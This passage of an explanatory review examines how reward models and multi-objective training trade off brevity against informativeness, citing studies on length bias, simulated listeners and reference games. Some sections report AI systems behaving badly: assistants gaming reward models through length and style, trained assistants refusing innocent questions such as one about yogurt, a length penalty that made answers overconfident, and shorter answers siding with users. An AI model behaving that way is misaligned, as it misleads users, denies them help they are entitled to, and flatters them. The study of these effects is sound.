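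The "intent" that their decoder recovers is narrower than a listener's purpose. The decoder learns what different answers to a prompt have in common, and Lu and colleagues assume that any variation among them, such as in verbosity, is noise. But good answers to the same prompt can differ because people need different amounts of detail. The decoder would discard much of what separates the answer about beans for the novice from the one for the experienced cook. It also did no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, so it is little help in predicting which of two relevant answers people want.

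*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* takes a similar approach, in which a language model guesses the instruction from the answer and the reward is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction. Across 13 small models, this method picked the best of four answers 60% of the time on a test of staying on topic, compared with 27% for the best ordinary judging method. On factual accuracy, precise instructions and mathematics, it scored between 23% and 28%, while choosing at random would give 25%.

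The researchers excluded a set of one-word answers because the method can't handle them. Scoring an answer by how well it reveals the question favours repeating common ground, which partners in the tangram game learned to leave out. For example, if a cook asks how long to simmer soaked beans, "About an hour and a half" fully answers him. Nobody could recover his question from that answer, but he doesn't need it repeated because he already knows what he asked.

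### Length bias and its reversal

Length is the best-known feature that reward models favour regardless of the question. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that assistants most commonly earn reward without improving by exploiting writing style, especially length. *CoLD* (2025) addresses the same bias in models that score individual steps of reasoning, and attributes it partly to length itself and partly to redundant phrasing.

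In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured how length bias affects accuracy. Their ordinary reward model, based on Gemma 2, agreed with human raters 81% of the time when the raters preferred the longer answer, but only 48% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. After Zhao and colleagues trained the model to make its scores depend less on length, the figures were 69% and 66%, and overall accuracy rose by about one point.

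They also found that reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly. They treat this curve as a bias to remove, but we would also expect it if the first few sentences helped readers a lot and later ones added little. Zhao and colleagues accept that people may genuinely prefer more detailed answers. A plot of reward against length can't show whether longer answers earn more because of bias or because they help readers more, since it doesn't measure what readers gained.

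Several newer reward models have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used school mathematics problems, where a correct answer can be padded and still be correct. Each reward model chose between a wrong answer of about 184 words and a right answer that was either about 171 words long or padded to about 477. The table shows how often each model chose the right answer.

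| Reward model | Right answer at normal length | Right answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones of similar length, and did well when the right answer was padded only because it scored longer answers higher. Developers had trained the three newer models on data curated to remove this bias, and seem to have overcorrected. When the right answer was padded, these models scored the shorter wrong answer higher between 29% and 44% of the time. A reader would normally still prefer the right answer, even if some of the padding made it harder to follow.

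The reversal supports the artifact view in one respect. The same padding raised one reward model's accuracy by 34 points and lowered another's by 25. Readers' needs hadn't changed, so the difference came from how developers had built and trained the models. A reward model's tendency to score long or short answers higher is therefore poor evidence of what readers want, or of how much brevity they would give up for information.

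But this error can be fixed without knowing who is reading, because almost everyone who asks for help with a mathematics problem wants the right answer. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without any information about users by finding and removing a direction in each reward model's internal activations that distinguished padded answers from concise ones. When the reward models then picked the best of 64 answers to new problems, the average correlation between reward and length for answers to the same problem fell from 0.076 to 0.007 in absolute size. The picks were correct 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1%, so in ordinary use the bias had been reducing accuracy only slightly on these problems.

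Correcting a reward model's length bias would not help with the two cooks who send the same prompt about kidney beans, because the model would still rank the answers the same way for both. The artifact view predicts that any fixed preference about length will be wrong for someone. The view that each reader faces a real trade-off predicts the same thing if readers value their time differently.

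## What happens when separate qualities are rewarded in training

When developers train an assistant on separate scores for completeness, relevance and brevity, raising one score often lowers another. A real conflict between informativeness and brevity could cause this, but so could bad writing by the assistant, errors in a reward model, or the way the developer adds the scores together. In the last three cases, readers don't have to give up information to save time, so competing scores alone don't show that the conflict is real.

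### Three rewards in competition

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, documented this competition in detail with a language model that is tiny by current standards. The model received a factual question and some passages of background, and wrote a paragraph in reply. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive text, claims that were wrong or that the passages didn't support, and missing information. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model for each kind of error, then trained the language model to maximise

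w₁ × (sum over clauses of ±1 for relevance) + w₂ × (sum over sentences of ±1 for factuality) + w₃ × (completeness of the whole answer)

minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. They fixed w₂ at 0.5 and w₃ at 0.3, and varied only the weight on relevance.

| Setting | Relevance weight | Clauses scored relevant | Sentences scored factual | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
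| Short | 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| Long | 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

None of the three settings beats another on every score. The rewards also conflicted during training. Relevance rose for the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell and then recovered. Wu and colleagues compare relevance and completeness to precision and recall in a search engine, where returning more results finds more of what the user wants but also adds irrelevant results.

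They then removed one reward at a time and measured the results on a separate set of questions.

| Rewards used | Clauses scored relevant | Sentences scored factual | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality reward | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

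Without the relevance reward, the model copied large parts of the passages into its answers, which became 76% longer. Without the factuality reward, it answered directly, ignored the passages and made things up. Without the completeness reward, it was concise and accurate but left out relevant information.

The formula explains much of this. It has no term for the reader's time, and every extra true sentence earns 0.5. An irrelevant one with two clauses also loses twice the relevance weight, so its net reward, ignoring completeness, is −0.3 in the short setting, −0.1 in the medium one and +0.1 in the long one. With no relevance reward, it always earns the full 0.5, so copying raises the reward. The lengths in the tables therefore depend on the weights the researchers chose, and are weak evidence of how much anyone wanted to read.

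Short answers also appear less accurate partly because accuracy is measured as the share of sentences that are factual. More than 80% of the factual errors annotators marked were in direct answers to the question, rather than in background information. If an answer has one wrong sentence and one right one, adding two correct sentences copied from a passage raises its score from 50% to 75% without correcting the error.

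### What counted as irrelevant

The relevance reward model matched annotators' judgments on about 70% of clauses. Wu and colleagues looked at 20 of its mistakes, and all of them concerned background information that the annotator had accepted and the model had rejected, or the reverse. The model rarely made a mistake about a direct answer.

Whether background belongs in an answer depends on what the person asking already knows, and neither the annotators nor the reward model had that information. This mattered more because the questions came from a dataset of ambiguous ones. If someone asks who won the cup without giving a year, a complete answer has to cover several years, though the person probably had one in mind and doesn't need the rest. Some of the competition between relevance and completeness therefore arose because one answer had to serve people who meant different things. To find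 out how much, researchers would have to tell the model which meaning each person intended and train it again.

### Answers that beat both rivals

Wu and colleagues also trained a model on a single overall preference score, and the model with three rewards beat it on relevance, factuality and completeness at once. The single-score model was therefore not on the trade-off frontier. The short, medium and long settings may not have been either, since they show only what one training method could achieve with one small model.

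Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, searched directly for better answers. They also counted the pairs of answers in which at least two axes favoured different answers. In the original HelpSteer dataset, this happened in 12% of pairs with three axes, 16% with four and 18% with all five. It happened in 54% of pairs in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions with answers scored for helpfulness and harmlessness.

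HelpSteer's low share of conflicts, 18%, depends on Li and colleagues' choice to reward longer, more detailed answers on the verbosity axis. On the other 82% of pairs, all five axes favoured the same answer, which was therefore also the more verbose one. If a developer rewarded brevity instead, all of those pairs would become conflicts, and the share would rise to at least 82%. Li and colleagues converted HelpSteer's ratings into pairs themselves, so the exact figures may depend on how they did it.

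Conflicting pairs, in which each axis favors a different answer, are a problem for training. Li and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains an assistant on pairs without a separate reward model. In its simplest form with two axes, the developer gives each axis a weight. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the best-fitting gap between the answers in a conflicting pair is the one that a reward model learns when raters split 60 to 40. A conflict between two qualities therefore has the same effect on training as a disagreement between two people, and with equal weights the assistant learns no preference from the pair. When Li and colleagues raised the share of conflicting pairs, results got worse on both axes. At 90%, one method did little better than no preference training.

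Li and colleagues addressed this by creating a third answer for each conflicting pair. They trained one model per axis and blended the models in various proportions. The blended models wrote drafts, then criticised and rewrote them. The researchers kept a draft only if its estimated score was higher than those of both original answers on every axis, and they trained the assistant to prefer it to both.

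Scores from a separate reward model confirmed that this worked on HelpSteer. Compared with the better of the two original answers on each axis, the new answers scored 6% higher on correctness and 27% higher on verbosity. On BeaverTails, they scored much higher on harmlessness but 12% lower on helpfulness, a drop the filter was supposed to prevent. The filter relied on the trained models' own estimates, which differed from the separate reward model's scores.

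Many of the HelpSteer conflicts were therefore between particular samples, like the two clumsy replies about kidney beans that a third reply could beat. But a higher verbosity score means a longer answer, so the experiment found answers that were longer and more correct. The dispute is about whether answers can be shorter and more informative. The same search, favoring lower verbosity scores instead of higher ones, would be a much better test.

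There is some evidence that rewarding separate qualities can work on certain tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes models trained on school mathematics problems with a reward for conciseness as well as accuracy. The models tended to repeat themselves and wander off the subject less, while keeping enough reasoning to get the answer right. This evidence comes from sample outputs, so it doesn't show how often the models did this.

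### How often two scorers agree

Another way to measure conflict is to check how often two reward models rank a pair of answers in the same order. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) did this in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, using answers from a model not trained for either quality. Two unrelated reward models would agree on 50% of pairs.

Scorers for harmlessness and helpfulness agreed only 26% of the time. Scorers for humour and helpfulness agreed 36% of the time in one dataset and 38% in another. This pair is the closest to brevity and informativeness, because the humour scorer gives higher scores to short, casual replies and the helpfulness scorer to thorough ones. For summaries of Reddit posts, scorers for overall quality and for faithfulness to the post agreed 44% of the time, which is close to chance. When Lee and colleagues replaced the quality scorer with another one, their assistant wrote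 nearly identical summaries whatever weights they gave it. A low rate of agreement on one task is therefore weak evidence about other tasks.

Low agreement can also come from a bad scorer. In one of the datasets, assistants that put a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness scorer used in training gave these refusals high marks, but another harmlessness scorer gave them low marks. Part of the conflict with helpfulness therefore arose because the training scorer misjudged what is harmful. Lee and colleagues report that BeaverTails doesn't have this problem, because its questions are harmful and should be refused. Yet the rate of agreement was 26% in both datasets, so the rate alone doesn't show whether a conflict is real or comes from a faulty scorer.

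### Competition from adding up the scores

The arithmetic of training can make rewards compete even when every score is right. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) studies a common method in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt and learns from how they compare. The method standardizes each reward within the group of answers, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and then adds the standardized rewards together.

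Suppose a model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem. All eight are correct, but one is slightly too long, so its length score is 0.01 below the others. Correctness contributes nothing to the totals because it is the same for every answer. Standardizing magnifies the difference in length, giving the longer answer a total of −2.47. In another group, four answers are correct and of a good length, and the other four are wrong. Each wrong answer gets −1.87. The slightly long answer in the first group is therefore penalized more than the wrong answers in the second.

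Developers often try to protect correctness by withholding the reward for brevity from wrong answers. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does this when training a model to be concise. Leng and colleagues used a similar rule, but the rule doesn't help in the first group, where every answer is right. When they removed the length rewards and a second quality score for writing, results improved 7.9 points on mathematics and fell 5.3 on writing. The drop on writing may be due to removing the quality score rather than the length rewards.

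Their own method changes the length scores only as much as needed to ensure that an answer with a higher main score, such as correctness, never gets a lower length score, and that answers with a perfect main score all get the same length score. On average across mathematics, coding, following instructions and writing, it did better than seven other ways of combining the rewards and better than using no length rewards.

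Some of the competition between correctness and brevity was thus a by-product of standardizing. But Leng and colleagues removed it by giving correctness absolute priority. In a group of correct answers to a mathematics problem, the model now gets no credit for being brief. That is one way to weigh the two qualities, and a user in a hurry might prefer another.

### When a short answer is enough

For some questions, a few words tell the reader everything she asked for. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, collected 304 such prompts in a benchmark called YapBench. It has 126 factual questions, 118 requests for a single line of code and 60 messages with too little content to act on, such as "help", where the best reply is usually a brief question. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest answer that would still be correct, clear and sufficient for a typical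 user. An assistant's score is the number of extra characters:

surplus = max(0, length of the answer − length of the shortest sufficient answer)

Each model's overall surplus was the average of its median surpluses for the three types of prompt. Among the 76 models tested, the wordiest had more than ten times the surplus of the least wordy, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model with 23 extra characters. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied with the planet's name, while three newer models added facts such as Jupiter's diameter. Newer models were slightly wordier overall, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21, so date accounts for about 4% of the variation.

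The same model could be terse on one type of prompt and wordy on another. GPT-5.2 had a median surplus of 21 characters on requests for code and 190 on messages with too little content. Other models answered the same prompts briefly, which suggests that much of the surplus was learned in training. The conflict here appears when samples are compared, and almost no reader would lose anything she needs if the answer were shorter.

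YapBench can't show how common such cases are. Borisov and colleagues rewrote or removed prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about the shortest sufficient answer, and those were probably the prompts on which readers' needs differ most. The benchmark also has no prompts where detail is useful, such as "How do I cook dried kidney beans?", so an assistant that was curt with everyone would get an excellent score.

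### A length penalty with side effects

If so much text is surplus, a developer might simply penalize length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using the reward

r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

with λ at 0, 4 or 8 and four training runs for each value. With the strongest penalty, answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, or by about 17%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, didn't change. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%.

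The model's average expressed confidence also rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. The chance that a randomly chosen correct answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%, where 50% is no better than guessing. Training without the penalty had left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change.

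Lamparth and colleagues explain that penalizing length discourages hedging, and that reward models treat the lack of hedging as confidence. Phrases like "I'm not certain, but" add length, so they are easy to cut.

This reward has the same form as the RSA speaker's utility, but a different first term. The RSA speaker would keep a hedge that helped the listener reach the right belief. Lamparth and colleagues' model was instead rewarded for a high score from a reward model, so it could save words by cutting whatever affected that score least.

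It is less clear whether brevity itself reduced accuracy. An answer to a trivia question needs only a few words, so 170 tokens left plenty of room for it. But some models recall facts better when they write more before answering, and a length penalty would discourage that. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the less reliable confidence is a loss of information, because readers use confidence to decide whether to check an answer.

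### Why ordinary tests miss the shift

Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when a developer removes one bias from a reward model and training exploits another instead. They classify attempts to remove a bias by whether the true quality of the trained assistant's answers improves or worsens, and by whether another feature with no bearing on quality changes.

| | Quality rises | Quality stays the same | Quality falls |
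|---|---|---|---|
| No other feature shifts | Success | No effect | Overcorrection |
| Another feature shifts | Success with a side effect | Substitution | Harmful substitution |

They add a category for corrections whose result depends on which set of answers the developer used to measure the bias. The length penalty was a harmful substitution because answers became more confident and less accurate.

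Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, checking, for example, how often it picks the better of two. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

Their proof uses a simple example. Each answer has three features, which we can think of as length, confidence and quality. The original reward adds all three together, and the corrected reward leaves out length. In the test set, the features are uncorrelated. But in the answers of the assistant that the developer is about to train, length may have a correlation of a with confidence and b with quality. Rewarding length then raises or lowers the other two features along with it, and removing length from the reward undoes this:

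change in average confidence = −a/β

change in average quality = −b/β

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If a = 0 and b = −0.5, the assistant's long answers tend to be worse, and the correction succeeds. If a = 0 and b = 0.5, its long answers tend to be better, and the same correction lowers quality. If a = 0.5 and b is slightly above zero, confidence shifts and quality falls, which is harmful substitution. The reward model and the test set are identical in all three cases, so the test results are too.

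The proof assumes that the test answers differ from those of the assistant being trained. If a developer tests on the assistant's own answers and knows β, she can estimate the effect of the correction by giving more weight to the answers that training will favour. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the assistant rarely wrote before training.

A more dependable solution is to train the assistant with and without the correction, then compare both quality and other features. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is enough to tell the outcomes apart, provided the developer tracks the right features. They surveyed 30 published papers on reducing bias, and none reported all the necessary evidence. They also retested one published correction for length bias on five reward models. Across all prompts, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell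 from 0.32 to 0.04, but among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now scored shorter answers higher.

The framework still has no listener, because true quality depends only on the prompt and the answer. If an assistant's answers about kidney beans are long because they explain the danger, removing the reward for length makes them worse for novices and better for experienced cooks.

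### Separate scores as instruments

Separate scores could be worth keeping even if much of the competition between them is an artifact. They let developers adjust an assistant's behaviour, as Wu and colleagues did with their short, medium and long settings. Lee and colleagues let the user choose, by training a single model to follow an instruction at the start of the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." This took 9 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 102 hours to train a separate model for each of 11 settings. If readers value their time differently, a similar control for length would be useful however well the assistant knew them.

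Separate scores may also make annotation more consistent. Wu and colleagues found that annotators agreed more about specific errors than about which answer was better overall, and both tasks took about six minutes per question. The reward model for completeness predicted 70.9% of comparisons correctly, while the one for overall preference predicted 57.2%. The models were tested on different comparisons, so part of the gap may be because the completeness comparisons were easier. Even when annotators agree about what is missing from an answer, they may not know whether the person who asked needs it.

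Third, separate scores make an assistant easier to audit. When Wu and colleagues removed the factuality reward, they could see that relevance had gone up while accuracy and completeness had gone down, which a single overall score would have hidden.

Reward bias substitution weakens the case for adjusting behaviour this way. In the length penalty experiment, answers got shorter as intended, and a developer who tracked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have been satisfied. But a control labelled "shorter" can also make an assistant more overconfident. Adding more scores only partly solves this because, as Lamparth and colleagues accept, even the best test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures.

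The same result is a reason to use more scores in auditing. A developer can measure confidence, accuracy and flattery in the trained assistant's answers without rewarding any of them, so training doesn't directly push the assistant to exploit those measures. Measuring flattery makes sense if the developer penalizes length. In 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, Lamparth and colleagues found that answers taking the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage an assistant to agree with its users, although it had no significant effect on flattery in their own training runs.

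## Whether a model of the listener can replace separate reward axes

Scores for completeness, relevance and brevity are proxies for how an answer helps its reader, which is harder to observe. A developer could replace those scores in training with a listener, usually another AI model, and reward the assistant when the listener reaches the right belief or finishes the task. If informativeness and brevity conflict only because scores leave out the listener, this kind of training should improve both without a separate reward for brevity.

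### Training on success and cost

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test so far in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*. They trained a model to be the speaker in a version of the tangram game, in which pairs of people get briefer and clearer as they play. Each game used either four photographs or four tangram figures. Every image came up five times over 20 turns, and both players had a record of all the earlier turns.

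In training, both players were AI models, and each turn had four steps:

1. The speaker wrote four descriptions of the same image.
2. The listener made a guess from each description.
3. The researchers took the shortest description that led to a correct guess, and paired it with every description that was longer or led to a wrong guess.
4. They added one of the four attempts, chosen at random, to the game's history.

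They then trained the speaker to prefer the winner of each pair. For photographs, the pairs came from 500 games, or 10,000 turns.

Suppose the four descriptions of a photograph have 3, 6, 9 and 12 words, and the listener guesses wrong only from the shortest. The six-word description wins all three of its pairs, because the three-word one failed and the other two are longer. When the same photograph comes up for the fourth time, the listener may guess correctly from the three-word description, because earlier turns have shown what it refers to, and that description then wins instead.

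No training pair compares a description with one from an earlier turn, so the training doesn't directly reward shortening descriptions as a game goes on. An extra word counts against a description equally in every round, and only the amount the listener can work out from a few words changes.

Vaduguru and colleagues then had people play as listeners in 63 games with photographs and 60 with tangrams. The table shows how the results changed during a game.

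| | Photographs | Tangrams |
|---|---|---|
| Message length | 41% shorter | 29% shorter |
| Success | up about 15% | up 27% |
| Listener's response by the fourth repetition | 52% faster | 35% faster |

Like the directors in the human games, the model mostly dropped function words such as "the". The researchers hadn't given it any examples of people shortening their descriptions.

Listeners responded faster to this speaker during the photograph games, but afterward they had no clear preference between it and the others. A developer who relied on ratings at the end of a conversation would have missed the improvement.

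### What the cost term does

Vaduguru and colleagues also trained a speaker on success alone, using pairs of descriptions in which one worked and the other didn't. People picked the right image more often with this speaker, but its messages were much longer and grew by another 7% over the game. It settled on consistent wording for each image but kept repeating the whole message. By the last repetition, people took longer to respond to it than to the speaker trained on both success and message length.

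A speaker trained only to prefer shorter descriptions, whether or not they worked, did far worse. With GPT-5-mini as the listener, accuracy on photographs fell almost to 25%, the rate expected from guessing.

These results partly support the artifact view. With a fixed penalty on words, messages became shorter and more successful as the listener's context grew. But the view also predicts that training with a listener makes a separate reward for brevity unnecessary, and here it didn't. The speaker trained on success alone was more accurate but wordier than the one trained on both success and brevity. That looks like a conflict for one listener, though two trained models aren't enough to establish a trade-off frontier, and a better speaker might match the higher accuracy in fewer words.

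The need for a cost term may also reflect what the simulated listener lacked. It read descriptions of any length without effort, much like the ideal reader in Blackwell's theorem, so extra words could hurt the speaker's score only by causing a wrong guess. The human listeners had to spend time reading. If the training had defined success as picking the right image within five seconds, a realistic listener would have failed on long messages, and some of the pressure to be brief would have come from the success measure itself. On this reading, the cost term accounts for reading time, which the listener model left out. A model that included reading time would still face the trade-off, but brevity would not need a separate score.

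### Ranking success before brevity

Vaduguru and colleagues ranked the descriptions rather than giving each one a single number, such as its success minus a penalty for each word. Any description that works ranks above any that fails, and among those that work, the shortest ranks first. To use a single number, they would have had to search through many ways of combining success and length, some of them hard to optimize.

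This ranking needs no weight because it treats success as all or nothing. If P can only be 0 or 1, the RSA speaker's utility, ln P − k × length, is −k × length for a description that works and minus infinity for one that fails. As long as k is positive, changing it alters the gaps between the successful descriptions but not their order.

The ranking can go badly wrong when success is probabilistic. In the earlier example, answers of one, three and eight sentences led a novice to cook kidney beans safely with probability 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99. Suppose a developer tries each answer on a different simulated novice and prefers the shortest one that worked. The one-sentence answer beats the three-sentence answer whenever it works, which is 60% of the time. The three-sentence answer wins only when it works and the one-sentence answer fails, which happens 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of the time. So the one-sentence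 answer wins 62.5% of the resulting preference pairs between the two, even though it puts four novices in ten at risk.

In general, if a short answer works with probability p and a longer one with probability q, the short answer wins most of their pairs when

p > (1 − p) × q

A short answer that succeeds just over half the time beats a longer one that always works. The rule can therefore favor brevity over success, even though it seems to put success first.

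The developer could avoid this by testing each answer on many simulated novices and keeping only the answers that reach a minimum success rate. A minimum of 90% would select the three-sentence answer, and a minimum of 95% the eight-sentence one. But she would then have to choose the minimum, just as she would have had to choose k.

The ranking also treats all failures alike and ignores how sure the listener was. In the simulated games, the listener always picked the image it rated most probable, so a description that left it 40% sure of the right image and 20% sure of each of the others would count as a complete success. That does little harm in a game, but a cook who is only 40% sure that her beans need boiling doesn't know enough.

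### Brevity without a listener, and with one inside the model

Models can learn some of the same brevity by imitation, without a listener in training. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, used software to link different mentions of the same thing in 2,000 television scripts. They built 11,106 pairs from later mentions that were shorter than the first, and trained language models to prefer the shorter mention to a repeat of the original phrase. They used another 10,135 pairs to train the opposite preference for first mentions, so that the models wouldn't use a shorthand before the listener had heard the full version.

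In the test, the models had to describe everyday items, such as a dustpan, to GPT-4o-mini without naming them. Over six rounds, one model's messages shrank by 26%, from 42.1 characters to 31.0, and another's by 14%, from 48.4 to 41.6. Accuracy rose over the same rounds and ended close to that of the original models, which hadn't become briefer. People's messages became shorter still, reaching 17.3 characters, though this figure excludes the 35.5% of human speakers who kept changing their descriptions.

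These models had learned that later mentions are usually short, which is true of human conversation but doesn't show whether a particular listener has understood. Hua and colleagues point out that people shorten their messages to save effort and be more useful, and that the models have no awareness of either goal. They leave to future work the case where a speaker notices confusion and returns to the longer wording. An assistant that had learned only the pattern might keep using a shorthand after its user had forgotten what it meant.

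An older method puts the listener inside the training objective. White, Mu and Goodman (2020), in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, trained a small speaker model to minimize

loss = −ln P(target | utterance, context) + cost of the utterance

where P comes from a listener model that had learned from human descriptions. This is the RSA utility with its sign reversed. A full RSA speaker compares every possible utterance each time it speaks, which is impractical with a real vocabulary. White and colleagues' speaker does that work once, during training, and afterwards produces an utterance directly. They call this amortizing the reasoning.

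In a game about telling three colours apart, separately trained listener models picked the right colour from this speaker's descriptions 94% of the time, compared with 67% for a speaker that ignored the other two colours. This speaker also used more words when the colours were similar. A speaker trained only on whether each guess was right or wrong never mastered the game. Feedback from the internal listener was much more detailed because it showed how each word changed the probability of success.

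The successful speaker's language also became less like ordinary English, which researchers call language drift. White and colleagues couldn't tell whether people would find the new wording creative or incomprehensible, because all their listeners were models. They did split the data in three, so that the listeners in the final test had learned from different examples than the listener inside the speaker.

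### What success means when there is no right image

Unlike a reference game, most requests to an assistant don't end with a correct or incorrect choice, so developers need another definition of success, and researchers have tried several.

One is a completed task. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had GPT-4o-mini play a user with a hidden goal, such as a particular article to write. For each possible reply, they simulated the next few turns of the conversation and scored how it went:

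reward = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The tokens counted are the ones the user reads and writes, λ is the penalty per token, and another model scores how engaging the conversation was. The table compares an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before training, the same model instructed to ask questions, and one of the trained versions.

| Task | Measure | Original | Told to ask questions | Trained |
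|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Similarity to the goal article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| | Tokens per conversation | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| Code | Tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| | Tokens per conversation | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| Mathematics | Correct solutions | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| | Tokens per conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

Success rose and conversations got shorter on all three tasks. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4% compared with the original model.

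The simulated user made the reward axes more accurate but didn't replace them, since the formula still has separate terms for success, length and interactivity. When Wu and colleagues applied the same terms to the immediate reply alone, the results on documents were worse. In one of their examples, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. A judge of helpfulness preferred a complete-looking program that made several wrong assumptions. Simulating the next turns favoured a reply that asked about those assumptions first, because the conversation then ended with working code.

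After this training, the model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions in a separate set, up from 16%. As a side effect, it also asked for clarification more often on clear questions, and the share of those it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, came closer to doing without a cost term. They began with very detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details, and turned the rest into a short request. The assistant could question a simulated user who knew the full description but revealed only what the assistant asked about. It then wrote instructions for an image generator and received

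reward = (total weight of the hidden details it recovered) / (total weight of all the hidden details)

This formula has no penalty for length or for the number of questions. Brevity still matters because some of the simulated users run out of patience and stop answering, and the assistant doesn't know when that will happen. If someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue, an assistant that asks about the food first may not get to ask about the table.

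In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, users of the trained assistant produced images that matched a reference significantly better, with fewer questions and in less time. This is good evidence that a listener model can replace a separate score for brevity. The developer still has to decide how patient the simulated users are, and this choice serves the same purpose as k. But researchers can measure patience in real users, so they have a better basis for setting it than for choosing a penalty per token.

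A listener can also succeed in a way that defeats the purpose of the conversation. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) trains a tutor on how often a simulated student solves the problem after their conversation. It adds a weighted score for teaching quality, because a tutor rewarded only for correct solutions would probably give many answers away. The separate score makes up for the fact that the student's success comes too early to show whether she has learned anything.

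Another possible definition of success is the user's satisfaction over the whole conversation. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user rates each turn, and the assistant's reward is the average rating. Assistants trained this way met more checklist requirements than those trained on an outside judge's ratings, and the training took much less computation. However, if reading takes the simulated user no effort, there is no obvious reason it would rate a long answer lower.

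A developer could instead test understanding by asking the listener follow-up questions. Hong and Roth (2026) did this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using explanations that language models gave for their own yes-or-no answers. Readers predicted how the model would answer a related question. With 28 human readers, the explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. When other language models were the readers, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one.

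A reward based on the model readers would have greatly overstated how much people learned. Part of the gap between the model readers and people may come from the scoring, because the model readers could apparently decline to guess. The human results also count against using satisfaction as the reward, because people felt much surer after reading the explanations but were hardly any better at predicting the answers.

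### Simulated listeners that differ from real ones

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained several copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulated user it talked to. One simulated user was a language model told to role-play a user, and another was a model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. 283 people then worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

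The assistant trained with the role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained original, no better than chance, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned partner won 58.1%. Training with the role-player had raised the assistant's score in conversations with that partner from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the fine-tuned partner, however, the same assistant scored only 72.9, compared with 82.5 for the assistant trained with that partner. Using a larger model as the role-player did not significantly improve results, but using a larger fine-tuned partner helped.

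Training with more realistic partners didn't teach the assistant when to be brief. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned partner tended to lose when people wanted a short reply, and some of them found its writing too long. On a separate benchmark, it did not get significantly better at keeping to a requested length and format.

A speaker and a simulated listener can also settle on wording that works for them but not for people. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had people and GPT-5 play a five-round tangram game. The partners took turns as speaker, and every figure came up once per round.

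| Pair | Accuracy, first to last round | Words per message, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to about 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | about 30 in the last round |

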